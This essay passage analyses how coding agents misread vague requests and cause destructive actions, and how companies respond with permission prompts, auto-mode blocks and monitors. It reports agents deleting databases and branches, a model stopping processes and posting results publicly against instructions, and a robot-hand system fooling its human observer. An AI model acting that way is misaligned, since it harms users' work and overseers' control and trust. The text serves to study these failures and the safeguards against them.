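Researchers had noticed the difference between writing text and acting well before the incidents. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) used "language agent" for a system that can only produce text, almost the reverse of what "agent" means today. They considered such systems "arguably safer" than ones that act directly, because text gives them less control over their surroundings. They noted that someone could connect the text output to machinery, and mentioned an older worry that a very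 intelligent system might manipulate people into giving it that access. Coding agents didn't need to manipulate anyone, because companies connected the models to tools and sold them as products. However, Kenton and colleagues focused mainly on mistakes by a system's designers, and less on vague requests from its users.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) came closer. It lists four characteristics that make a system more of an agent. Two of them are underspecification, the degree to which the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how, and directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. The other two are pursuing a measurable objective and planning over a long period. The paper compares a search engine, where the user picks out and reads each paper for a literature review,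 with a system that does the whole review from a topic. The user of the second system doesn't need to specify which papers are relevant, and may not be able to.

The first two characteristics together describe what happened to Priya's branch. But Chan and colleagues used "underspecification" for something that makes a system more agentic, while we have used it for a gap in a request. They ran no experiment, and the harms they discuss are mostly slow and spread across society, such as the possibility that one rent-setting algorithm raised housing costs across the United States. The paper would not have led readers to expect deleted databases. It also predicted that likely failures would do little to stop companies from deploying such systems, given the money and hype behind them, and this more practical forecast has held up well.

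The other early warning was ToolEmu, a 2023 test for agents by Ruan and colleagues. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) cites it alongside Chan and colleagues in a passage on new risks from agents, where underspecification comes first. The passage was published five months before the Replit incident. It also makes the objection from tools, which is that chatbots often do harm when people act on their output, while agents can do harm directly.

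OpenAI's March 2025 post also listed as a possible failure an AI that acts on a user's behalf with unintended consequences. Companies evidently expected agents to make mistakes, because they built permission prompts. But a developer who had studied how chat users corrected misreadings might have made those prompts show the agent's interpretation of the user's instruction as well as the command.

Chat logs offered useful evidence that coding agents would rarely ask what the user meant. Chat models almost never asked, and the agents asked almost as rarely. The logs were less useful for predicting the best-known incidents, most of which didn't involve a vague request. A chat model has no live folders to delete through a Windows junction and no files in which to find a forgotten token, so even a perfect analysis of chat would have missed those failures.

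### How does a successful correction hide the failure?

The programmer's chat about old branches ended well, since the second script was right and nobody lost any work. A company that judges conversations by how they end would count it as a success. By that measure, the 1,000 requests in our example have a success rate of 98%, because readers fixed 80 of the 100 misreadings. If only first answers count, the rate is 90%. An agent often acts on its first answer, so 90% is the better estimate of how often it will act correctly.

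This argument is an inference from what chat logs contain. It doesn't rest on evidence that any particular company scored its conversations this way.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay describes a comparable mistake in medicine. Epic, a health software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One of its training inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In testing, the tool could therefore use a doctor's judgment that it wouldn't have when hospitals needed its prediction. Using a chat success rate to predict how an agent will behave repeats this mistake if the rate includes the user's corrections.

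*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* makes a related argument that training on human feedback can make problems less visible, and that an organization may keep training until it no longer sees any problems, even though their cause remains. In its example, a system learned to hold a robot hand in front of a ball so that the hand appeared to a human observer to be grasping it. In chat, by contrast, the problem disappears because the user really did fix it.

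A correction also gives developers unusually good evidence of a misreading. "No, I mean the ones we've already merged" shows both that the model misread the request and what the user wanted, so a company can easily find the mistake if it reads the middle of its conversations. But because nobody ran the ninety-day script, the log doesn't show that it would have deleted eleven branches with unmerged work. A developer could estimate such losses by running rejected scripts on copies of users' projects, though chat logs seldom include the project.

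### Did the later fixes work?

Companies did change their products once agents were in wide use. The changes to Claude Code in 2026 are the easiest to put dates on, and they both loosened and tightened its approval requirements. By April, Anthropic had removed permission prompts for some commands that only read files, and users no longer needed a special start-up option for auto mode, in which an automated check takes over most approvals. Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) then announced a new prompt in a mode that otherwise accepts the agent's edits. The prompt appears before the agent writes files that can run code.

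Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (2026) dates the release with the most relevant changes to June 19. In auto mode, Claude Code now blocks several Git commands that throw away local work, unless the user asked to discard it. It also blocks commands that destroy cloud infrastructure, unless the user asked to destroy that specific stack (a group of systems managed together). According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.183* (2026), the release also tightened plan mode's instructions so that the agent makes no edits until the user is ready.

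Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes* (2026) reports that in early July, auto mode also began asking before it deletes a folder and its contents if the command contains unresolved variables. These are placeholders for names or locations, and if one is empty, the command can delete far more than anyone intended.

The rule about stacks is sensible because it makes the user identify the target, and omitting the target did the most damage in UnderSpecBench. The rule could also stop an accident like the one that wiped Grigorev's course platform. But rules like these cover only the commands they list. The PocketOS agent deleted its volume through Railway's interface, which isn't in any of the rules. The listed Git commands don't include deleting a branch on a shared server either, and the programmer did ask for old branches to be deleted.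 Auto mode's general check might still stop either action.

The release notes don't report whether the new blocks reduced the damage. Tang and colleagues found a decline in developers' objections, but their data end in April 2026, so the decline can't be evidence that the blocks worked. A fair test would give the same vague requests to the versions before and after the change and compare what each deleted.

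OpenAI has published some direct evidence that a fix helped, though for a newer kind of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, staff saw unwanted behavior that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. It then replayed a small set of the earlier cases with these safeguards in place.

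The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no counts, graded the results itself, and notes that the replays didn't always reproduce the original behavior. In one of the misses, the model issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it could run. If OpenAI rated this miss low because nothing happened, it based the rating on luck and not on what the command could have done.

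This episode supports both sides of the argument. Limited release exposed a problem that testing had missed, and OpenAI acted on it before widening access. But earlier models had usually stopped when they hit a restriction, so experience with them gave little warning of one that kept trying. Because the model itself had changed, the case doesn't show the effect of tools alone.

### What if nobody notices the error?

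Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that most agent errors so far have been small, visible and easy to undo, which is what the approach depends on. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues studied caused damage that was hard to reverse. Boaz Barak makes the general case in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a response to a book that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone. He expects AI to improve continuously, so people would see many failures of growing size before any catastrophe and could learn from each, though he accepts that they might explain the failures away.

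One commenter in the discussion argued that the important gap is between failures people can observe and learn from and a failure that "kills the observer", and that continuous progress doesn't remove it. Another wanted companies to get today's failures, including deleted codebases, close to zero before building anything more capable. Both were worried about AI taking over the world, but the first argument also applies on a much smaller scale, because people can't learn from losing a branch if they don't know it is lost.

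The data from coding sessions can't show how many errors people miss, because they include only the ones a developer objected to.

Some errors are also impossible to undo, even when people notice them quickly. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to post results to GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The post did little harm, but a confidential legal brief posted publicly would be just as hard to take back.

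A company that learns from reported damage will therefore learn most about dramatic losses. The new blocks in Claude Code fit this pattern, since they mainly concern commands that wipe out files or whole systems. The company would probably learn nothing from the loss of Priya's branch, because she would have no reason to connect it to a session that ended in thanks. If the server kept deleted branches for several months, she could get her work back, and her request to restore it would leave a record of the agent's mistake.
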